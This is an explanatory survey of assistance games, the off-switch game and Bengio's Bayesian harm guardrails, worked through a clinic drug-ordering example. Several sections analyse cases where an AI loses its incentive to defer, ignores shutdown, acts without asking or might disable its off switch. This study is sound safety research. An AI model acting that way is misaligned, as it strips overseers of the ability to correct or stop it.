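# Combining uncertainty about human objectives with world-model guardrails in one AI system

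## Two sources of uncertainty and the case for using both

An AI agent that acts on people's behalf can be wrong about what those people want and about what its own actions will do. AI safety researchers have developed a family of designs for each problem. In the first, the agent has a probability distribution over the objectives its users might have, instead of a fixed objective, and learns from what they do, so it has a reason to ask before acting and to accept correction. In the second, a predictor examines each proposed action under many possible accounts of how the world works, estimates the chance of harm, and blocks the action if that chance is too high. A designer could put both into one system, and there are decent reasons to do so, though it is less obvious how much safety each part adds to the other.

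An assistant that orders and dispenses drugs for a small clinic could make two kinds of mistakes. It might misjudge the clinic's priorities, for example by buying the cheapest stock with a three-day wait when the doctors would gladly have paid for same-day delivery. Or it might understand those priorities perfectly and still give a patient two drugs that react badly together. Better knowledge of the clinic's priorities does little to prevent the second mistake. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) reports trials of similar agents on MedAgentBench, a set of medical-record tasks that includes ordering medications.

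### The basic vocabulary

An *agent* is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, and *reward* is a number that scores how well the outcome serves that goal. A patient getting the right drug on the right day might score high, while a crate of expired stock might score low. But nobody has given the clinic assistant the full scoring rule. Writers on assistance games represent everything unknown about the rule with one symbol, θ (theta). Each value of θ stands for one complete version of what the clinic might want.

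The assistant starts with a *prior*, the probabilities it assigns to the values of θ before seeing any evidence. It then uses Bayes' rule to update the prior to a *posterior*, in which the probability of each value of θ is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the evidence if that value were true. Suppose the assistant starts at even odds between "cost matters most" and "speed matters most", then sees a nurse pay extra for a courier. If a nurse would do this nine times in ten at a clinic that puts speed first, but two times in ten at one that puts cost first, the probability of "speed matters most" rises from 50% to about 82%. The assistant still has *objective uncertainty*, and if a mistake would be serious, it may do better to ask the head nurse before acting. *Deference* includes asking in this way and accepting a correction or a shutdown.

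A *world model* describes the outcomes of each action, usually as probabilities. The evidence rarely singles out one world model, so a careful system keeps several candidates. Each complete candidate is a *theory*, τ (tau), and the true one is τ*. Bayes' rule assigns weights to theories, as it does to values of θ. Bengio and others add a yes-or-no *harm variable*, H, which equals 1 when an outcome violates the safety specification, the statement of what must not happen.

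Suppose the assistant is about to dispense an antibiotic to a patient who already takes a blood thinner, and three theories are still plausible. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Theory | Posterior weight | Predicted chance of serious bleeding |
|---|---|---|
| The drugs do not interact | 70% | 0.1% |
| They interact weakly | 22% | 1% |
| They interact strongly in patients like this one | 8% | 40% |

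Averaging the predictions by weight gives a harm probability of about 3.5%, while taking the worst prediction gives 40%. If the clinic vetoes anything above a threshold C of 5%, it releases the packet under the first method and stops it under the second.

Averaging is more cautious than relying on the most likely theory, which here would give a risk of one in a thousand. But an average can give too little weight to a minority view that is correct. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, describe a committee whose members hold theories that fit the data equally well. One member is right, but no one knows which. A vote works only when the majority agrees with that member about harm. If the committee instead uses the highest estimate of harm from any member, its estimate cannot be lower than the correct member's.

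*Pessimism*, in this sense, can be too cautious. If the drugs do not interact, the patient goes without a good antibiotic. And with no limit on which theories count, some far-fetched one will predict disaster for almost any action. Designers therefore restrict the worst case to a *credible set*, the theories with enough posterior weight to take seriously. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) builds the set by adding theories in order of probability until they cover a chosen share of the agent's belief, for example 95%. In the clinic, a 95% set needs all three theories. A 90% set needs only the first two, which lowers the worst prediction from 40% to 1%, so the patient gets the antibiotic. The decision can therefore depend on the share that someone chooses. No choice of share helps if the true theory is not among the candidates, so results in this area usually assume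 *realizability*, meaning that τ* is among the candidates and has positive prior probability.

### Where the two designs came from

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Stuart Russell, introduced the current form of the assistance game in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They began with the problem of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. Inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot infers a person's reward from their behaviour, was already a partial answer, but they found two flaws in it. First, a robot that simply adopted the reward of a human who wants coffee would end up wanting coffee for itself. Second, the method assumed that the human acts efficiently, as if alone. This rules out teaching, since making a quick cup of coffee is a poor way to show someone how the machine works.

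Their remedy was a game with two players and one reward function. Only the human knows θ, but both the human and the robot receive the reward that the human's objective assigns. This gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, so neither behaviour has to be programmed as a separate goal. The off-switch game applies the same idea to shutdown. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) summarises it by saying that a robot can have reason to keep its off switch working if it treats the human's decision to switch it off as evidence about the human's utility.

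For years these games had around ten objectives or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (2025) reports an environment with about 10^400 possible objectives. Theoretical work also continues. The assistant in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still keeps a Bayesian posterior over the human's goals and updates it after each human action.

Russell took the idea further in his book *Human Compatible*. In *AI Scientists*, a 2023 blog post, the Montreal deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio describes Russell's proposal as an AI that estimates its uncertainty about human preferences and acts conservatively as a result. Bengio instead argues for AI systems that produce theories and have no goals, which would avoid most of the problem of aligning their goals. He was concerned about how current systems learn, because many theories fit any body of data and ordinary training may settle on one of them without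 anybody noticing. If people did need an AI that acts, the theories could be used to reject any action whose probability of major harm exceeded a tiny threshold set by humans.

That check became the main focus of his safety work. In early 2024, Bengio's *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* identified confidently wrong predictions about harm as one of the main things to avoid in a superintelligent system. The committee paper followed that August with a mathematical bound on the probability of harm. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) named the whole proposal *Scientist AI*. This is a non-agentic system with a world model that generates theories and a second part that answers questions by averaging over them. The latest version, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues,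 2026), calls the question-answering part the *Predictor*. It gives requirements, but not a finished algorithm, for the step that prepares the Predictor's training data.

### World model, specification, verifier

The two lines of work met in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), a position paper that Russell and Bengio co-wrote with fifteen others. They argue that testing alone cannot give strong assurance about a capable AI, because testers may miss faults. They want a quantitative guarantee, produced using three components. A world model describes how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states, in terms of that model, which effects are acceptable. A verifier then shows that the system meets the specification relative to the model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

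For the clinic, the world model would cover how drugs act in the body and how suppliers behave. The specification might forbid dispensing a combination that causes serious injury, and the verifier would be the calculation that compares the estimated risk with C. One of the paper's examples is a medical diagnosis agent whose world model describes human physiology and environmental causes of disease.

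The scheme also shows how far a guarantee can be relied on, since a proof about a poor world model gives little assurance about patients. Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models from level 0, which means no world model, to level 5, where the specification must hold in every possible world. A distribution over theories learned from data, as Bengio has in mind, is at level 2 unless it passes further checks.

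Dalrymple and colleagues also list the assistance game among the ways to obtain a specification, and suggest that one could verify that an AI is beneficial to the human within the game. They acknowledge that most sources of data fit more than one reward function, even with unlimited data, and that the inference depends heavily on assumptions about how people choose. For example, the nurse may have paid for the courier because the usual supplier did not answer the phone.

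Uncertainty about what people want and uncertainty about the world partly overlap. In the 2024 work by Bengio and colleagues, the posterior over theories can include different interpretations of "harm", and what counts as harm depends partly on what people want. But that posterior describes what people would find unacceptable, and it need not rank all the acceptable things the clinic assistant could do.

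### What each design misses

An agent that is uncertain about human objectives asks good questions about what people want, but the standard assistance game treats the rule for how actions change the world as given, and only θ is hidden. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* similarly observes that these games mainly formalise uncertainty over human objectives. Suppose the clinic assistant has a world model in which the antibiotic and the blood thinner do not interact. It asks whether the doctor prefers the cheap version or the fast one, and either answer leads to the same injury. A human can prevent the injury only by noticing the interaction unprompted. More deference would help if it meant that a pharmacist checked every packet, but then the assistant would save the clinic very little work.

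A guardrail has the reverse gap. It can stop the dangerous packet, but passing the guardrail means only that an action's estimated risk of *specified* harm is low. The assistant could spend the year's budget on branded drugs, or put routine refills ahead of the patients the doctors most wanted to see treated, while every order stayed under the threshold. The guardrail's designer could widen the specification to cover all of this. The broadest specification on the scale used by Dalrymple and colleagues encodes everything humans might want in every context. To write it, the designer would have to take on the whole problem that assistance games were meant to solve by having the assistant ask people what they want.

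The case for combining the two designs is that each at least partly addresses an assumption of the other. Bengio and colleagues nearly make this case in their 2025 proposal. They describe the guardrail as a second layer that complements the agent's existing safety mechanisms, and they suspect that stronger guarantees would need constraints on the agent's design. They suggest starting with a Scientist AI turned into an agent. Uncertainty about human objectives would be another such constraint, and they cite the 2016 work on assistance games as a precedent for acting conservatively when human intentions are uncertain.

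This argument gives a reason to expect some benefit, but how large it is depends on whether the two parts tend to miss the same cases. They might well do so if the system learned both what counts as harm and what the clinic wants from the same faulty records.

### A veto outside the agent, or pessimism inside it

There are two ways to join the designs. The first puts the guardrail outside the agent. The agent uses its beliefs about θ to choose an action, and the guardrail estimates P(H = 1) for that action and allows it only if the estimate is at or below C. If the clinic assistant proposes the antibiotic and the guardrail returns a worst-case estimate of 40%, which exceeds C, the assistant has to propose something else or call the pharmacist. The guardrail needs no access to the agent's reasoning, so in principle it could be fitted around any agent. However, Bengio and colleagues require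 it to be at least as cognitively capable as the AI it guards, so that the agent cannot easily get around it.

In the second arrangement there is no separate veto, and the caution enters the agent's own planning. For each available action a, the agent works out

min over τ in the credible set of Σ_θ P(θ) · R_τ(a; θ),

where R_τ(a; θ) is the expected reward if theory τ is true and people want θ. It then picks the action with the highest result. It averages over what people might want and takes the worst case over how the world might work. The clinic assistant would rank the antibiotic low from the start, because its value collapses under the third theory, and would probably look for a different drug without anyone having to stop it.

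The outside guardrail has its own definition of harm, H, which can stay fixed even when the agent's beliefs about θ are wrong. The pessimistic planner has no H or C, so it treats an injury as bad only to the extent that its beliefs about θ imply it is. If it wrongly concludes that the clinic cares about little except speed, it will pick the action with the best worst-case delivery time.

### What exists so far

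Simpler working guardrails exist. *OSGuard* (2026) describes a prompted model that checks each action of a computer-using agent before execution, blocks those it classes as unsafe or unrelated to the task, and returns short feedback so the agent can revise. *SafePred* (2026) is closer to the outside arrangement because it uses a language model as a world model to predict the consequences of an action. Neither is used with an agent that plans over a distribution of human objectives.

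The agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* partly combines the two approaches, since it plans for the worst case and sometimes defers to a human mentor. However, its uncertainty is over world models, with no separate distribution over θ. The newest layered design, from Lu and Bengio (2026) in *AI Safety*, places the Predictor alongside software controls and independent checks and lets the system pass difficult decisions to a human. This design is only a proposal, and its agent is given a goal instead of inferring one. As of October 2026, no published, working system appears to put a full assistance-game agent behind a Scientist AI guardrail.

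## An agent that is uncertain what people want

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the assistance game formally by listing its parts:

- a set of world states, S;
- a set of actions for the human and another for the robot;
- a rule T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) that gives the probability of each next state once both have acted;
- a set of possible objectives, Θ, one of which (θ) is the human's, though the robot never observes it;
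- a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which both players receive;
- a prior over the starting state and θ, which both players know;
- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

In the original game, both players move at the same time and then see what the other did. A round is easier to follow if the human moves first, as in the 2026 papers discussed below. The nurse pays for a courier, and the assistant updates its belief about θ. In the earlier example, the probability it gave to "speed matters most" rose from 50% to 82%. The assistant then places an order or asks the head nurse. Asking is an action like any other in the game, and it helps only if the answer might change what the assistant does next.

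Because θ is the only private information, the robot does not need to remember the whole history. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that in at least one optimal pair of strategies, the robot chooses its actions using only the current state and its belief about θ.

In one of their examples, a paperclip is worth θ to the human, where θ is between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the robot initially considers every θ equally likely. It expects the human to make two staples if θ is below 1/3, two paperclips if θ is above 2/3, and one of each otherwise. If it sees two staples, θ must be between 0 and 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. The robot will learn nothing more about θ, so it can act as if θ were exactly 1/6. Making 90 staples is then worth 75, making 50 of each is worth 50, and making 90 paperclips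 is worth 15.

The human in this example also has a reason to teach the robot. At θ = 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each item is worth 1, so if she ignored the robot she would make two staples. The robot would then make 90 more staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, and the robot makes fifty of each, worth 50.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied deference through a single decision by a robot that a human can switch off. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human is U. The human knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

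Acting at once is worth E[U], the average of U under the robot's beliefs. Switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so the robot gets U or 0, whichever is larger. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)]. The incentive to defer is the difference between waiting and the better of the other two options:

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

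For any U, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0. Its average is therefore at least as large as both E[U] and 0, so Δ cannot be negative. Δ is strictly positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

Suppose the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ = 0.5 and standard deviation σ = 1. Then E[max(U, 0)] = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative probability and φ the density of the standard normal. This is 0.5 × 0.691 + 1 × 0.352, or about 0.698. Acting at once is worth 0.5, so Δ is 0.198. All of the gain comes from the 31% of cases in which acting would have done harm, with an average loss of 0.64.

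This gain exists only because the human's decision depends on U. If the off switch were triggered at random, waiting would never do better than the better of the other two options, acting and switching off.

### When the reason to defer disappears

Δ depends on how uncertain the robot is. With the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.25, Δ falls from 0.198 to about 0.002. An assistant that learns well will therefore have less and less reason to wait. This does little damage if it has learned the right thing, but it is a problem if the assistant is confident and wrong.

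Making a robot more uncertain about what people want can make it safer but less useful. A clinic assistant that had to ask about every box of gloves, for example, would be safe but too inconvenient for a clinic to buy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the effect of uncertainty in a version of the game where a designer builds a robot for an unknown customer. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian posterior. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but reduced its value, and the loss grew as the robot had more actions to choose from.

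The calculation also assumes that asking a question doesn't lower the payoff. If asking lowers it by c, the robot should wait only when Δ is greater than c. At a standard deviation of 1, the assistant would stop asking only if taking the doctor's time lowered the payoff by more than 0.198. At a standard deviation of 0.25, a reduction of 0.01 would be enough.

Human error weakens the incentive as well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, worked out the value of waiting for any belief about U and any pattern of human error. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability q, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth

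(1 − q) · E[max(U, 0)] − q · E[max(−U, 0)].

The first term is the gain from good actions that the human allows, and the second is the loss from bad actions that she allows by mistake. Applied to the running example, with a mean of 0.5 throughout, the formula gives these limits:

| Standard deviation of the robot's belief | Δ with a rational human | Error rate above which the robot acts without waiting |
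|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.198 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 0.042 | 7% |
| 0.25 | 0.002 | 0.4% |

A fairly confident robot, in other words, will overrule a person who is right 99 times out of 100.

These limits probably understate how reliable people are, since the formula assumes that mistakes are equally likely at high and low stakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead model a human who errs mostly when the stakes are low. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, object that Wängberg and colleagues unrealistically model a mistaken human as minimising her own utility. Their own model uses a human who is rational within cognitive limits. They prove that a robot stays under such a person's supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about her utility, rather than relying on a single best guess.

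Benavoli and colleagues also find that a sensible person can look irrational when forced to choose between options she cannot rank. Suppose the assistant makes a doctor choose between a drug that works faster and one that causes less nausea, and she considers neither better. She may choose one on Monday and the other on Thursday. An assistant that assumes she can always rank two options will treat the change as an error and have less reason to defer to her. The researchers recommend letting people say that two options are incomparable.

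### A prior that leaves out the true objective

The failure that most damages a safety argument is an error in the robot's model of human objectives. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2018) constructed scenarios in which errors in the robot's parameterised reward function remove its incentive to follow shutdown commands. Carey draws the robot's reward function from a distribution, so it does not always match the human's.

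Suppose the clinic's assistant considers only two objectives, "cost matters most" and "speed matters most", but the doctors mainly want to prescribe fewer sedatives. A supplier offers a large, cheap batch of sedatives for same-day delivery. U is positive for this order under both objectives, so E[max(U, 0)] equals E[U] and Δ is zero. Any downside to asking, or any chance that the doctor will make a mistake, makes Δ negative.

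A correction doesn't help much either. If the doctor cancels the order, the assistant has to explain this using the two objectives it has. Both imply that she wanted the sedatives, so under either one she would cancel only by mistake, with a probability of perhaps 5%. Because this probability is the same under both, Bayes' rule leaves the assistant's beliefs about her objective unchanged, and it concludes that she pressed the wrong button.

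*New paper*, a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes Carey's point that a shutdown button is for when all other assurances have failed. In the off-switch game, whether the robot accepts shutdown depends on the same prior and reward model that may have failed. Carey therefore suggests looking for systems that follow shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small verified module.

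There is some dispute about how much of this is a criticism. According to the LessWrong post *cirl corrigibility is fragile*, the inventors of the assistance game never believed, as far as the post's author knows, that it solved the problem under Carey's assumptions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did list misspecified models as future work. They also pointed out a gap that exists even with a correct prior. In their game, the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision. If it had other sources of information, it might have reason to disable its switch, use those sources, and then decide for itself whether to act.

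The off-switch result seems sound, but it gives good reason to expect deference only from a robot whose prior is roughly right. It gives no protection when the prior is badly wrong, which is when a clinic would most want the switch to work.

### When each side knows something the other does not

A perfectly rational human can still lack a fact that the robot has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the off-switch game to such cases. In them, a robot that shares the human's objective may have reason not to defer even to a rational human.

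For example, suppose an AI assistant has just received a recall notice for a patient's usual drug, and the patient's doctor has not seen the notice. The assistant considers switching the patient to a substitute. The doctor knows whether the patient is allergic to the substitute, but the assistant only estimates a 20% chance of an allergy. Given the recall, switching is worth +5 if the patient is not allergic and −10 if they are.

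The assistant often proposes substitutes to save a little money, and the doctor rejects them because changing drugs confuses patients. If there is no allergy, she values a switch at −1 without a recall and 5 with one. The request form has no space for reasons, and she puts the chance of a recall at 5%. Even if she knows there is no allergy, the switch is worth 0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × 5 = −0.7 to her, so she refuses.

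The assistant can predict this refusal, so waiting is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−10) = 2. So Δ is −2, and the assistant makes the switch without asking, even though the doctor knows about the allergy and shares its goal. If it could show her the recall notice, she would approve the switch only when there was no allergy. Waiting would then be worth 0.8 × 5 = 4, and Δ would be +2.

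Better communication fixes this example. The doctor and the assistant could also agree in advance that a certain kind of request means a recall. But if the assistant knows far more than it can tell her, no such agreement will cover everything it knows. This limit matters for any system in which a person approves actions through a narrow interface, and it matters more as the assistant comes to know more than the person.

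### From toy games to larger ones

For a long time, the main practical objection to assistance games was that nobody could solve a large one. *AssistanceZero* addresses this with a game in Minecraft, where an assistant helps a person build a house from a complete plan, θ, that only the person can see. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding one of ten block types (including air). A correct block earns one point and an incorrect block loses one.

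PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, failed at the game. Most blocks that an untrained assistant places are wrong, so the PPO assistant learned to build almost nothing. Even with extra engineering, it built about 7% of the house. AssistanceZero uses a neural network to predict the plan and the human's next action, and a separate search procedure that uses both predictions to compare possible moves.

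The researchers also needed a model of how people build. They recorded 18 sessions with five people and trained several models. Models that only maximised reward finished houses much faster than real players and predicted their moves poorly. The best assistants came from models that combined imitation of the recordings with planning. Working with one of these models as the simulated human, the assistant built 26% of the house and cut the human's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert helper built only 3%.

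The researchers then tested the assistant with real people, who rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. Participants also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than when building alone. The assistant learned from corrections. If it had built a wall too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

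This is good evidence that an agent can keep track of an enormous number of possible objectives and be useful, but weaker evidence about safety. The assistant could only move, place a block, break a block or do nothing, so it could not ask questions, and it had no off switch to protect or disable. A misplaced block also lowers the score by only one point and takes one action to remove, while most mistakes in a clinic are more serious and harder to undo.

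The Minecraft houses come from a fixed collection, but people often change their minds during a conversation. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that lets the set of possible goals grow and shrink as the person talks. Someone might ask for cake ingredients, then specify a vanilla cake for twelve, then add that it must contain no dairy. A language model proposes candidate goals, compares them in pairs and drops the unlikely ones. The method improved alignment with users' intentions in shopping, household robotics and coding tasks, but Ma and colleagues do not claim that it is optimal or that its beliefs converge.

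### New guarantees and their conditions

Two theoretical papers from 2026 are about how quickly a person can get a robot to understand what she wants. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* uses a block-building task with two possible shapes. Two blocks are already in place, and the human and the robot will add one each. The first shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top. The human wants the first shape and puts her block at the side.

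If the robot assumes she acts as if she were alone, it expects her to choose the side every time if she wants the first shape, and half the time if she wants the second. If its prior for the first shape is b, its posterior after she chooses the side is 2b/(1 + b). A prior of 20% rises only to 33%, so even if she wants the first shape, the robot puts its block on top and completes the wrong one. Putting her own block on top would rule out the first shape altogether. So if she wants the first shape and b is below 1/3, no move gets her what she wants.

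The proposed robot instead assumes that the human chose her move with the robot's reaction in mind. If she had wanted the second shape, she could have made that clear by putting her block on top, with no disadvantage to herself. When she puts it at the side, the robot therefore infers that she wants the first shape, and its belief in that goal approaches 100% from any starting point. This works only if each goal has its own signalling moves, those moves don't disadvantage the human, and she is almost perfectly rational. "Corrigible" here means that the human can steer the robot towards any goal on its list, so Carey's problem of a missing goal remains.

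In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a game that repeats for T rounds, with preferences that may change from round to round. They measure *assistance regret*, the gap between the total reward the human and the assistant earn and a fixed share (1 − 1/e, or about 63%) of what the best joint strategy would have earned in hindsight. Their algorithms keep this gap to the order of T^(3/4), or T^(1/2) if the two agree on a code beforehand. If each round's reward lies between 0 and 1, the average gap over 10,000 rounds would be about 0.1 per round without a code and 0.01 with one, leaving out constants and logarithms. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can achieve such a guarantee for a larger share unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most computer scientists believe is false.

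These are the first guarantees of this kind for efficient learning in repeated assistance games, but they depend on two strong assumptions: the human, like the assistant, follows a prescribed algorithm, and the assistant sees the reward after each round. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also leave open the case of a long interaction under one fixed preference, which is closer to what a clinic needs.

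### The forecast that nobody checks

In a combined system, this agent supplies a probability distribution over θ, a proposed action and, when Δ is greater than the cost of asking, a reason to consult someone. It predicts the action's effects using the given rule T and does not check that prediction. Some later versions hide part of the current state, as Ma and colleagues note, but the agent still relies on T to predict each action's effects.

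The off-switch game makes a similar assumption, though less explicitly. It assumes that the human knows U, the value of the action, which requires her to know the action's consequences. Suppose neither the doctor nor the assistant knows that the antibiotic and the blood thinner interact. The assistant may still calculate a positive Δ and ask the doctor, who approves because the prescription looks fine to her too. The assistant then treats her approval as evidence that U is positive and becomes more confident in an order that will injure the patient.

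## A bound on the probability of harm

The doctor and the assistant miss the drug interaction because neither checks the assistant's forecast. A guardrail could check it, but it would also have to work without the true theory of the world. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio and colleagues prove that a system can still calculate an upper limit on the risk of an action, as long as the true theory is among those it considers. The work is theoretical apart from one small experiment, and the final version appeared in the proceedings of the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence.

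### From data to a verdict

The guardrail checks each action when the agent proposes it, because no one could test a system beforehand on every situation it might meet. A check has four steps:

1. The guardrail takes in the data so far, D, such as past actions and their results.
2. It uses Bayes' rule to work out the posterior weight of each theory, P(τ | D).
3. It calculates the probability of harm under each theory, P(H = 1 | x, τ, D), where x is the situation together with the proposed action.
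4. It combines these probabilities into one estimate and vetoes the action if the estimate is above C.

In a simple version of step 3, a theory gives the chance of each possible next state, and a separate rule gives the chance that a state is harmful. The guardrail multiplies the two for each state and adds the results.

Suppose the clinic's assistant proposes the antibiotic for the patient on a blood thinner. The guardrail has records of patients elsewhere who took both drugs, but the records show only whether a clotting test was abnormal. The guardrail starts with three theories, each with a prior of one third. The numbers are again invented.

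| Theory | Chance of an abnormal test | Chance of serious bleeding | Weight after 8 patients, 1 abnormal | Weight after 20 patients, 2 abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interaction | 10% | 0.1% | 51% | 68% |
| Weak interaction | 20% | 1% | 45% | 32% |
| Strong interaction | 50% | 40% | 4% | 0.04% |

The results from the first eight patients have a probability of 0.1 × 0.9^7 = 0.048 if the drugs do not interact, 0.042 if they interact weakly and 0.004 if they interact strongly. Dividing each probability by their sum gives the weights. The weighted average of the three predicted risks of serious bleeding is 2.2%, and the highest is 40%. With C at 5%, the guardrail's verdict depends on whether it uses the average or the highest.

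### Why a majority vote gives no guarantee

Suppose the committee of experts from the 2024 paper has 100 equally credible members, and 99 of them put the risk of serious bleeding at 0.1%. The remaining member puts it at 40% and is right. A majority vote would release the packet. Averaging the estimates would also release it, since the average is about 0.5%, roughly one eightieth of the true risk.

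The average is at least the true theory's weight multiplied by the true risk, so the true risk is at most the average divided by that weight. If the weight is 1%, for example, an average of 0.5% is compatible with any true risk up to 50%. But no one knows which weight to divide by, because no one knows which theory is true.

Using the highest estimate avoids this problem, but a useful guarantee also needs a rule for when the evidence against a theory is strong enough to ignore the theory. Bengio and colleagues give one rule for independent data and another for data that depend on earlier data.

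### When the data are independent

Data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) if each record is a fresh draw from the same source, like patient files picked at random from a large archive. For such data, a theorem by Joseph Doob implies that the posterior weight of the true theory approaches 100% as records accumulate, given realizability and a countable list of theories.

Bengio and colleagues use this to build a cautious estimate. For each theory, the guardrail multiplies the posterior weight by the predicted probability of harm. It then selects the theory τ̃ with the largest product and uses that theory's predicted probability of harm as its estimate. After enough data, this estimate is never below the true risk.

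The proof is short. Write h(τ) for the probability of harm under τ, and suppose the true theory already has the highest posterior weight. Then

P(τ* | D) · h(τ̃) ≥ P(τ̃ | D) · h(τ̃) ≥ P(τ* | D) · h(τ*).

The left-hand inequality holds because no theory has more weight than τ*, and the right-hand one because no theory has a larger product than τ̃. Dividing by P(τ* | D) gives h(τ̃) ≥ h(τ*).

After eight patients in the clinic example, the products are 0.0005 for no interaction, 0.0045 for a weak one and 0.017 for a strong one. The guardrail therefore uses the strong-interaction estimate of 40% and blocks the packet. After 20 patients, the weak-interaction theory has the largest product, so the estimate falls to 1% and the guardrail allows the packet.

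The theorem does not establish how much data is enough. If the interaction is strong, there is about a 1 in 5,000 chance that two or fewer of the 20 tests come back abnormal. The guardrail would then estimate the risk at 1% or less when it was actually 40%. More data would eventually correct the estimate, but the patient might have taken the antibiotic by then.

The length of the wait depends on how much the theories' predictions differ. On average, each record raises the logarithm of the odds in favour of the true theory by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of predictions are. If the interaction is strong, it typically takes about 21 tests to multiply the odds against the weak-interaction theory by 100. If there is no interaction, it takes about 126, because a rate of 10% is harder to distinguish from 20% than 50% is.

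If two theories make the same predictions about the data, no number of records will show which is right. Suppose no recorded patient ever takes both drugs, and the guardrail gives the no-interaction theory a weight of 99.9% and the strong-interaction theory 0.1%. The products of weight and harm probability are about 0.001 and 0.0004, so the guardrail will use the no-interaction theory's estimate of 0.1% forever, even if the interaction is strong. The theorem rules this out by assuming that all the theories make different predictions about the data.

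Bengio and colleagues also call the i.i.d. assumption unrealistic. An assistant's data come partly from its own decisions, which change as it learns.

### When the data depend on earlier events

The second result needs neither assumption. Each observation can depend on everything before it, including the agent's own actions, and several theories can make the same predictions. For a chosen failure probability δ, such as 5%, the bound holds at all times with probability at least 1 − δ.

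The guardrail first ranks the theories from the highest posterior weight to the lowest. It puts a theory in the credible set if

weight of the theory ≥ α × (weight of the theory + weight of all theories ranked above it),

where α is a number between 0 and 1. A smaller α gives a larger set. For any α above 0 the set is finite, because each theory it admits raises the running total by a factor of at least 1/(1 − α), and the total cannot exceed 1. The guardrail's estimate is the highest probability of harm under any theory in the set. If α is below δ · P(τ*), this estimate is at least as high as the true risk, at every time and for every action, with probability at least 1 − δ.

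In the clinic, P(τ*) is one third, so with δ at 5% the guardrail needs an α below 0.0167. Suppose it uses 0.01.

| Records so far | Average risk | Highest risk in the credible set | Verdict by average (C = 5%) | Verdict by credible set (C = 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 patients | 2.2% | 40% | Release | Veto |
| 20 patients | 0.4% | 1% | Release | Release |

After eight patients, the strong-interaction theory has 4% of the total weight, which is more than α, so it stays in the set. After 20 patients, it has dropped out. With an α of 0.1, it would have dropped out after eight, but the theorem would then allow a failure probability of more than 30%.

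*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* uses a different rule, which adds theories until they cover a chosen share of the belief, and this can give a different answer. After eight patients, the no-interaction and weak-interaction theories together cover just under 96% of the belief. A 95% set would therefore leave out the strong-interaction theory and give an estimate of 1%.

### Why the true theory stays in the set

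The proof depends on how far the true theory's posterior probability can fall by chance. Bengio and colleagues track its inverse, W = 1 / P(τ* | D), which rises when the evidence is misleading.

Suppose there are two theories with equal weight, so W = 2. The chance that the next blood test is abnormal is 50% under the true theory and 25% under its rival. If the test is abnormal, the true theory's weight rises to 2/3 and W falls to 1.5. If it is normal, the weight falls to 0.4 and W rises to 2.5. Each result has a 50% chance, so the expected value of W is still 2.

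The same thing happens with any number of theories. After an observation z, Bayes' rule gives a new W of

[Σ_τ P(τ | D) · P_τ(z)] / [P(τ* | D) · P_τ*(z)].

To find the expected value, we multiply this by P_τ*(z), the true probability of z, and sum over all observations that are possible under the true theory. P_τ*(z) cancels, leaving the old W multiplied by a weighted sum of probabilities, which is at most 1. The expected value of W therefore never rises, and a process with this property is called a *supermartingale*.

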